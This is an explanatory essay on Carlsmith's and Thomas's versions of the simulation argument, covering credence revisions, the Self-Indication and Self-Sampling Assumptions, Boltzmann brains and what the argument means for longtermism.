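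In a second possible world, a very rich civilization runs 10¹⁸ simulations of exactly that situation. This sounds far-fetched, so you might start out thinking it a trillion times less likely than the first world. But if you treat each simulated Earth as a further chance for your experiences to occur, you must conclude that you are a million times more likely to be in the second world than in the first.

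More science won't help, because the simulated Earths can contain the same scientific evidence. It is then hard to see what estimates of the power of planet-sized computers add to the argument. You could use the same reasoning to favor a "demon farm", where vast numbers of demons deceive vast numbers of people. You could perhaps even rule out the view that sims can't be conscious, just because worlds with conscious sims have more conscious observers.

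Carlsmith calls this an "epistemic pascal's mugging". In an ordinary Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it dominates your decision. Here, a huge number of observers dominates your beliefs in the same way.

You may be able to resist the argument. The squid and ancestor-simulation cases compare worlds with the same number of observers, and the only question is where you are among them. A lone Earth and a civilization with 10¹⁸ simulated Earths have different numbers of observers, so what you agreed to in Bertha's quiz doesn't fix their relative priors. You can give the larger world an even lower prior. Or you can refuse to count its extra Earths as extra chances, so that it remains a trillion times less likely than the lone Earth.

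The core constraint survives this restriction, but Carlsmith worries that it only hides the problem. He spreads credence over a thousand simulated planets because each is another opportunity for his observations to occur, and it isn't clear why that reason should stop applying when the worlds differ in size.

### What to do with the 20%

Even if you accept Core constraint for early-seeming people, you still have to decide what to believe overall. Carlsmith starts with someone who hasn't yet considered the simulation argument. She is almost certain that she isn't a sim and that the stars are real. She gives 99% to Comp, his label for Bostrom's claims about computing power, and 20% to the claim that most early-seeming people are sims. Core constraint rules out this combination, because it puts nearly all of the 20% on her being a non-sim in a world full of sims. The thesis gives four examples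 of how she might revise her credences:

| | She is a sim | Comp is true | The stars are real | Most early-seeming people are sims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the argument | ~0% | 99% | ~100% | 20% |
| Move the 20% to being a sim | ~20% | 99% | ~80% | 20% |
| Drop the 20% | ~0% | 99% | ~100% | ~0% |
| Doubt the computers too | ~36% | ~80% | ~64% | ~16% |
| Keep the 20%, given that she is a non-sim | ~100% | ~100% | ~0% | ~100% |

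In the first revision, which Carlsmith calls Bostrom-like, she keeps her views about how many sims there are and accepts that she may be one of them. But both objections to Type 1 arguments then apply again. She trusts Comp more than her beliefs about the stars, and she is almost certain that, if she is a sim, she is right about the computers outside the simulation.

If she gives up the 20%, she can keep her beliefs about the stars and her confidence that she isn't a sim. But she hasn't learned anything about whether civilizations run simulations, so she seems to be changing her mind only to avoid an unwelcome conclusion. Carlsmith compares this to the scientist in the white room deciding that her button must be about to malfunction, because otherwise she would probably be a sim.

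In the third revision, she moves a fifth of her total credence to being a sim in a world where Comp is false. Her credence in Comp, given that she is a sim, is then about 16/36, or 44%, which fits the intuition that sims know little about the computers outside. But she has to become much more confident that she is a sim, and neither Core constraint nor her evidence about computers requires her to move that fifth.

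In the last revision, she still thinks that if she is a non-sim, there is a 20% chance that most people like her are sims. To keep that opinion, she has to become almost certain that she is a sim. Thomas offers an argument for this revision. Carlsmith says he doesn't know what one should conclude, and that the revisions can be combined.

### Thomas's expected ratio

One objection is that sims know little about the computers outside their simulation. Thomas avoids it by asking what our evidence shows if we are not sims. In that case, the computers we study are in the unsimulated world, and our descendants may run the simulations.

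His main premise, High expectation, is that if we are non-sims, the expected ratio of sims to non-sims is high. He restricts the premise to people living on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. The expected ratio is the average of the possible ratios, weighted by their probabilities, so it can be high even if there will probably be no sims. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion sims per non-sim is enough to make the expected ratio 1,000.

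Thomas then proves that the odds of being a sim are at least as high as this expected ratio. For any ratio r, you are r times as likely to be a sim in a world with that ratio as to be a non-sim in one. Adding up all the possible ratios gives

P(sim) ≥ Σ r × P(non-sim and ratio = r).

Dividing both sides by P(non-sim) gives

P(sim) / P(non-sim) ≥ Σ r × P(ratio = r | non-sim).

The left side is the odds of being a sim, and the right side is the expected ratio given that you are a non-sim. The odds can be higher than the expected ratio because you might be a sim in a world with no non-sims of the relevant kind.

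In Thomas's example, if you are a non-sim, there is a 90% chance that there are no sims and a 10% chance that there are 100 for every non-sim. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The odds that you are a sim must then be at least 10 to 1, as we can show by giving each possibility points in proportion to its probability. Being a non-sim in the world with sims gets 1 point. Being a non-sim in the world without sims is nine times as likely, so it gets 9, and being a sim in the world with sims is 100 times as likely, so it gets 100. The totals are 100 points for being a sim and 10 for being a non-sim.

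### The limits Thomas accepts

This argument also needs Admissibility to hold, at least roughly. Thomas sees a tension between meeting this condition and keeping the expected ratio high. A very narrow definition of the class guarantees Admissibility, but few sims will fit it, so the ratio will be low. A looser definition lets in more sims but leaves out evidence that might show you aren't one of them.

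His example is that we would ordinarily say we know the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. Simulators would find it easier to fake the empty parts than to simulate them. If the class includes only people whose universes really are old and mostly lifeless, few sims belong to it. If it includes everyone whose universe looks that way, a non-sim's universe really is as it looks, which may give her extra evidence that she is not a sim.

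Thomas offers three possible replies. The first is that evidence consists only of appearances, which sims share, though he prefers an externalist view. The second is that the appearances make it so likely that we are sims that even a non-sim can't know her universe is as old and empty as it looks. He thinks this is defensible but admits he has no compelling argument for it. The third is to concede that a non-sim has evidence that she isn't a sim, but hold that she can still reasonably doubt it, given how things appear.

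He also denies that discovering simulations would necessarily make us more likely to be sims. Suppose people at the ground level run 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more that run none. Of the 10,100 simulated worlds, only 100 contain simulations. If all the worlds have equal populations and you know nothing else, the odds that you are a sim are 10,100 to 1. If you then learn that your own world contains simulations, the odds fall to 100 to 1. Thomas notes that the reasoning may be more complicated if the simulations contain exact duplicates of you, as they do in Carlsmith's lab.

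### Which credence to hold fixed

Carlsmith's reply would apply even if the class were easy to define. He accepts the mathematics but denies that we must accept High expectation. In his version of the case "Sims seem extremely unlikely", expert forecasters, who take for granted that we are non-sims, give a one-in-a-billion chance that all the evidence against simulations is misleading and humanity will run a billion billion of them. The expected ratio is then about a billion, so anyone who accepts their figure as a credence given that we are non-sims must be almost certain that we are sims.

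Carlsmith answers that the forecasters haven't taken the simulation argument into account. Under Core constraint, their credence in being non-sims in such a world should be at most about one in a billion billion, but they put it at one in a billion. Since we have to correct their figures anyway, he sees no reason to keep their forecast of what will happen if we are non-sims.

The same reply works with Thomas's numbers. Suppose that before considering the simulation argument, you were certain that you were a non-sim, and gave 90% to there being no sims and 10% to there being 100 for every non-sim. Leave the 90% alone and divide the 10% by 100 to 1 in favor of being a sim. About 9.9% then goes to being a sim, and about 0.1% to being a non-sim in a world with sims. The expected ratio, given that you are a non-sim, is now

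100 × 0.099 / (90 + 0.099) ≈ 0.11.

The odds that you are a sim are 9.9 to 90.1, which is also about 0.11. Thomas's theorem still holds, but your credence in being a sim is about 10% rather than 91%.

Thomas and Carlsmith disagree about which credence to hold fixed. As long as you were certain that you were a non-sim, your overall credence that there are many sims and your credence in this conditional on being a non-sim were both 10%. Once you take the simulation argument seriously, they can no longer both be 10%. If you keep the conditional credence fixed, as Thomas does, your overall credence rises to about 92%. If you keep the overall credence fixed, as Carlsmith does, your conditional credence falls to about 0.11%.

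Neither change is easy to defend. On Thomas's view, a modest chance that our descendants will run simulations becomes near certainty that there are many sims. On Carlsmith's, you must become almost certain that if we are at the ground level, our descendants won't run simulations, although you have learned nothing new about them or their computers. Carlsmith concedes that this is also presumptuous, but thinks it less so than being certain you are a sim in a world where simulations seem impossible.

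The choice also depends on whether having more people like you in it makes a world more probable. Suppose your priors are 90% for a world without sims and 10% for a world with 100 sims per non-sim. If the number of people makes no difference to a world's probability, you get Carlsmith's result. If you count each additional person as another chance of having your evidence, as the Self-Indication Assumption does, you get Thomas's odds of 10 to 1. This is awkward for Carlsmith, who defends that assumption in the first chapter of his thesis, though he says he is unsure how to apply it to the real world. In *Erkenntnis*, Thomas (2024) thanks Carlsmith for helpful discussion but doesn't address his reply.

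## What the argument means for longtermism and AI risk

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermists consider it the top priority. Many of them belong to the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. The usual case for longtermism starts from the empirical claim that we can affect the lives of an enormous number of future people, because we live very early in the history of a civilization that could fill much of the universe. It adds the moral claim that the welfare of so many people deserves most of our attention.

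Carlsmith thinks simulation arguments give us reason to doubt the empirical claim. If we are sims, a vast future is less likely, because our simulators would need a great deal of computing power to provide one. If they did provide it, and our descendants used it to simulate huge numbers of people like us, the simulation argument would apply again inside our simulation, and we would probably be in one of the inner simulations. The same reasoning applies at each further level, so at every level we are unlikely to be the few early people whose choices shape a huge future full of sims.

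If we are not sims, then by Core constraint the world almost certainly contains few sims like us. That all but rules out futures in which our descendants run ancestor-simulations on a large scale. Humanity might die out before it has the technology to run them. But our descendants could also settle the galaxy and choose not to simulate their ancestors, so a world with few sims can still have a vast future.

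How much the argument weakens the case for longtermism depends heavily on how you revise your credences. Suppose you start out certain that you are a non-sim. You assign 50% to early extinction, 30% to a vast future without ancestor-simulations, and 20% to an equally vast future with a billion sims for every non-sim. If you then move that 20% to being a sim, your credence in being a non-sim with a vast future ahead falls from 50% to 30%. A longtermist who thinks the future matters millions of times more than the present has little reason to change priorities because of that drop.

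If you instead keep your credences conditional on being a non-sim, as Thomas would, your credence in being a non-sim falls to about one in 200 million. Half of that credence still goes to a vast future. If such a future would hold 10²⁰ people, its expected population is about 250 billion, far more than are alive today. Longtermists already faced the problem of whether to act on such small probabilities. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading defenders of strong longtermism, call this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

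Carlsmith says it isn't clear whether simulation arguments defeat longtermism or only lower the expected value of longtermist work. He thinks the answer depends on the probability that we are sims, how large our future might be if we are sims and if we aren't, which decision theory is right, and what good we could do in the near term instead.

### Does a larger population make a world more likely?

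The probability that we are sims depends partly on how we resolve a dispute about anthropic reasoning, the study of how to treat your own existence as evidence. Carlsmith introduces the dispute with a case he calls "God's extreme coin toss". You wake up alone in a white room and read a message from God, who has tossed a fair coin. On heads, he created one person in a room like this. On tails, he created a million. If the message is true, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

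According to the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you should multiply the prior probability of each world by the number of observers in it who have your evidence. Heads then gets ½ × 1 and tails gets ½ × 1,000,000, so your credence in heads should be about one in a million. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should multiply instead by the share of observers in a "reference class" (roughly, the observers you could have been) who have your evidence. Here everyone has your evidence whichever way the coin landed, so the share is 100% in both worlds and your credence in heads stays at one half.

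If you know more about who you are, SSA rather than SIA is the rule that makes you nearly certain. Suppose that God creates one person in a red jacket whether the coin lands heads or tails, and on tails also creates a million people in blue jackets. You see that your jacket is red. Each world contains exactly one person with that evidence, so on SIA you should give heads one half. On SSA you should be almost certain of heads, because on tails your chance of having the red jacket would be only about one in a million.

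The Doomsday argument applies the same reasoning to human history. Imagine that humanity will either die out after about 200 billion people have lived or survive until 200 trillion have. Ordinary evidence about wars and pandemics leads you to give 10% to the early end and 90% to the late one. If the reference class is all humans, people with your evidence make up a share of it that is 1,000 times larger if the end comes early. On SSA, your credence in an early end should therefore rise to

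0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1,000) ≈ 0.99.

A longtermist who accepted this would have to give up most of her hope for a vast future. SIA avoids the conclusion. Both histories contain the same number of people with your evidence, so your credence in an early end stays at 10%.

But SIA leads to a doomsday argument of its own. We see no aliens, so some step between lifeless matter and a civilization that spreads through space must be very hard. If the hard step comes after our stage, the universe contains more civilizations like ours, and so more observers like us. SIA therefore favors the view that most civilizations fail after reaching our stage. Carlsmith also cites Xu and Shulman's argument that SIA gives even more support to the possibility that a very powerful civilization is devoting much of its computing power to simulating people like us.

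SSA can point the other way. A mature civilization would presumably spend most of its resources on its own citizens and only some on ancestor-simulations. If those citizens belong to your reference class, you should have expected to be one of them, so not being one is evidence that no such civilizations exist. Carlsmith rejects SSA but still finds this argument somewhat persuasive. People sometimes use the simulation hypothesis to explain why they find themselves so early in history. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris 2023), he replied that even a sim should wonder why she isn't a posthuman in a spaceship, as nearly everyone else would be.

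### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment about two theories of the universe, the first with a trillion observers and the second with a trillion trillion. The evidence favors neither, and scientists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times more likely. Even if the experiment favored the first theory by a thousand to one, she would favor the second by a billion to one.

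Carlsmith agrees that this is a bad result, but argues that SSA leads to equally presumptuous ones. Suppose both theories put us at the center of a sphere of space, but the second puts far more people elsewhere in the sphere, all of whom can tell that they aren't at the center. A philosopher who accepts SIA will now wait for the experiment, while one who accepts SSA will already be certain that the first theory is true.

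Carlsmith thinks other consequences of SSA are worse. In one example, you are wearing a red jacket and nobody else exists. God is about to toss a fair coin and will create a million people in blue jackets if it lands tails. On SSA, you should be almost certain that the coin will land heads. In another example, you try to save a puppy from a rolling boulder by resolving to create a trillion people in blue jackets unless the boulder swerves. If you stick to your plan, SSA implies that you should expect the boulder to swerve.

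SSA also depends on the choice of reference class, a concept Carlsmith finds obscure. If God flips a coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees on heads, or ten humans on tails, a human's credence in heads under SSA depends on whether she "could have been" a chimpanzee. SIA doesn't require that judgment, because you count only observers with your evidence.

Carlsmith would like a theory better than either, but doubts that it could avoid the philosopher's conclusion, because of a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of the first waking. Carlsmith thinks that when she wakes, her credence in heads should be one third, because tails brings twice as many wakings. If tails brings a trillion wakings instead of two, the same reasoning makes her nearly certain of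 tails, which puts her in much the same position as the philosopher. He concludes that we should consider accepting the philosopher's reasoning, though he is cautious about applying SIA to the real world. One reason is the epistemic Pascal's mugging, in which a sufficiently large number of observers can outweigh almost any evidence, and the other is the problems raised by infinity.

### Infinite worlds and Boltzmann brains

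If you follow SIA and give any credence to an infinite world full of people with your evidence, you apparently end up certain that the world is infinite. You then can't tell which infinite world you are in. Suppose everyone has a red jacket in one such world, and only one person in a million does in another. If your jacket is red, you should surely favor the first world, but both contain infinitely many people in red jackets, and multiplying by infinity gives no usable answer.

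Worlds with infinitely many observers are a problem for simulation arguments even without SIA, because the arguments rely on the share of observers who are sims. A person in one of ten numbered rooms can give each room a credence of 10%, but if there were infinitely many rooms, she couldn't give each the same positive credence, because the total would exceed 100%. Bostrom suggests taking the share of sims within a sphere and seeing where it settles as the sphere grows. The answer then depends on where people are. With infinitely many sims and infinitely many non-sims, alternating them gives a share of one half, while placing nine sims after each non-sim gives nine tenths, even though the people are the same.

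Cosmologists also need a way to compare kinds of observers in an infinite universe, so there may be a solution. But Carlsmith told Wiblin and colleagues that, unlike simulation arguments, the solution might not divide credence evenly. Infinity could also undermine longtermism more directly. If we are sims, the physics outside our simulation may allow our actions to have infinite effects, which would seem to matter more than any finite number of future lives.

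Boltzmann brains are another reason for caution. In a large enough universe, randomly moving matter will occasionally form a brain with false memories, which falls apart almost immediately. Some cosmological theories imply that such brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, and that many have exactly your current experiences. The case for being a Boltzmann brain is stronger in one way than the case for being a sim, because you can't use your experiences to work out which observer you are if countless brains share them.

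Carlsmith is nevertheless confident that he isn't a Boltzmann brain. Nearly all Boltzmann brains are about to disintegrate, so anyone who thought she was one should expect her experience to stop at once, and it doesn't. He leans towards treating this continued experience as evidence against the theories that predict so many Boltzmann brains. A sim has no comparable reason to expect to disintegrate, so this reply doesn't work against simulation arguments. But Carlsmith suspects that parts of the two arguments succeed or fail together. If we can't take the conclusion about Boltzmann brains seriously, he thinks, either both arguments contain the same hidden confusion or our ordinary picture of the world needs further revision.

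### How to act if you might be a sim

Carlsmith cites the economist Robin Hanson (2001) for the idea that the simulation argument should make you more selfish, and Brian Tomasik (2016) for the idea that it should make you plan over shorter periods and care less about the long-term future. He also cites the philosopher Preston Greene (2020), who warns that investigating whether we live in a simulation could lead the simulators to shut it down. Whether they would do so depends on what they want. If they were studying how civilizations come to think about simulations, for example, they would have no reason to shut down a simulation as soon as its inhabitants started investigating.

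Carlsmith told Wiblin and colleagues that he had thought much less about practical questions than about the argument itself. He expects that knowing for certain that you were a sim would change what you should do. For someone who is unsure, he thinks a reasonable first approach is to act like a "basement person", someone who lives in unsimulated reality. He limits this advice to people who are trying to do good impartially.

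His main reason is that a non-sim early in history may be able to influence a vast future, whereas a sim can probably influence only a small one. Even if you think the two possibilities are equally likely, most of the good you can expect to do comes from the case where you are a non-sim. Longtermists already appeal to large stakes in this way, so the argument won't persuade anyone who refuses to let small chances of huge benefits guide their decisions.

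He also asks what we would want everyone in our position to do. Sims and non-sims who seem to live early in history have similar evidence. If they all decide that their choices hardly matter, the non-sims will neglect a future that does depend on them. In the essay he adds that your decision may be correlated with those of non-sims who reason as you do, which some decision theories say you should take into account even if you can't affect them causally. Wiblin pointed out that correlation could also make choices inside simulations matter more, if many similar sims are making the same choice.

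Carlsmith ends the essay by saying he would feel very bad if the argument led readers to become less altruistic, less concerned with protecting humanity's future, or less stable and responsible. He also doesn't want many people to give up altruistic work to study the argument. He refers readers to Chalmers, who argues that problems inside a simulation are as real and as morally pressing as problems outside one.

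### Trump and the janitor

Some people think being unusually influential is evidence of being a sim, since simulators would presumably take more interest in presidents than in janitors. Carlsmith tests this by comparing Donald Trump with a janitor in Des Moines. Both assign a 60% probability to sim blockers. In the remaining 40%, our descendants simulate all of early history many times and run a huge number of extra simulations of Trump.

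When he retold the case to Wiblin and colleagues with Elon Musk in Trump's place, he imagined 1,000 simulations of all of early history and a million of Musk alone. With those numbers, the janitor's credence in being a sim is

0.4 × 1,000/1,001 ≈ 39.96%,

and Trump's is

0.4 × 1,001,000/1,001,001 ≈ 39.99996%.

The extra million simulations make almost no difference, because neither man's credence that he is a sim can exceed his 40% credence that there are many sims. Even with only ten simulations of all of early history, the janitor's credence that he is a sim would be about 36%.

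Trump would need a reason to give sim blockers a lower probability than the janitor does, and Core constraint doesn't provide one. SIA would make Trump nearly certain that he is a sim, but it would do the same for the janitor. SSA might favor worlds in which Trumps make up a larger share of all people, but it also tends to favor sim blockers, for the same reason that it favors an early doomsday. Carlsmith suspects that people are really moved by a vaguer thought. A life like Trump's seems unlikely to them if everything is normal, so they conclude that something strange is going on, and they think of simulations because their friends talk about them.

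In the interview he mentioned people who have the same thought about working on AI. *Our Reality*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, presents a similar hypothesis, that we live in a simulation run by a "paperclip maximizer", a stock example of a powerful AI with a pointless goal. Under this hypothesis, the AI wants to see what kind of superintelligence humans create, and it probably runs many such simulations to sample the superintelligences that evolved species tend to produce. It saves computing power by faking most of the cosmos and of human history. One commenter on the post recalls joking, after a bullet narrowly missed Trump, that we live in an "importance-sampled simulation".

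If Carlsmith is right about Trump and the janitor, living just before the arrival of superintelligence adds little to the case that we are sims. Someone who already believes she is a sim might still use it to guess what the simulation is for. Carlsmith allows that Trump, if he were in a simulation, might learn from his life what kind it was.

He also thinks this reasoning is dangerous, because the more power people have, the more confident it would make them that they are sims. In the interview he gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Carlsmith imagines Petrov deciding that such a pivotal moment must be simulated, and trying to be interesting so that nobody shuts the simulation off.

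### The train to crazy town

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared following philosophical arguments to strange conclusions to riding a "train to crazy town". In a passage Carlsmith quotes, she says that people who focus on near-term problems get off before existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) becomes their only concern. Longtermists stay on, but there may be further stops, and Carlsmith thinks simulation arguments are among them. Longtermists often pride themselves on following arguments wherever they lead, so they can't easily dismiss these for being too strange. Cotra said that seeing where the train went next made her more sympathetic to people who had got off one stop earlier.

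Carlsmith dislikes parts of the train metaphor and told Wiblin and colleagues that he prefers a colleague's image of a wilderness. Someone can find simulation arguments interesting and give them some weight, but still require much more before changing her life because of them. This doesn't fit the image of a train with one route, where each passenger gets off at one stop.

Carlsmith favors what he calls "wisdom longtermism", which gives priority to reaching a wiser and more capable civilization that can deal with such questions better than we can. He admits that simulation arguments make this plan less safe than it sounds, because if we are sims, or if most civilizations at our stage fail, we may have no wiser descendants to take up the questions.

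There is little evidence that Carlsmith's work on simulations has changed what other longtermists or AI-risk researchers think or do. He writes that Cotra gave simulation arguments as one of her reasons for questioning whether longtermism should be effective altruism's only priority, but she did so before he published the essay. Thomas thanks him, but this shows only that the two discussed the subject. The reasoning in *Our Reality* resembles some that Carlsmith criticizes, but Bostrom is an obvious source for both. According to Carlsmith, philosophically minded effective altruists take simulation arguments more seriously than longtermism's best-known books suggest.
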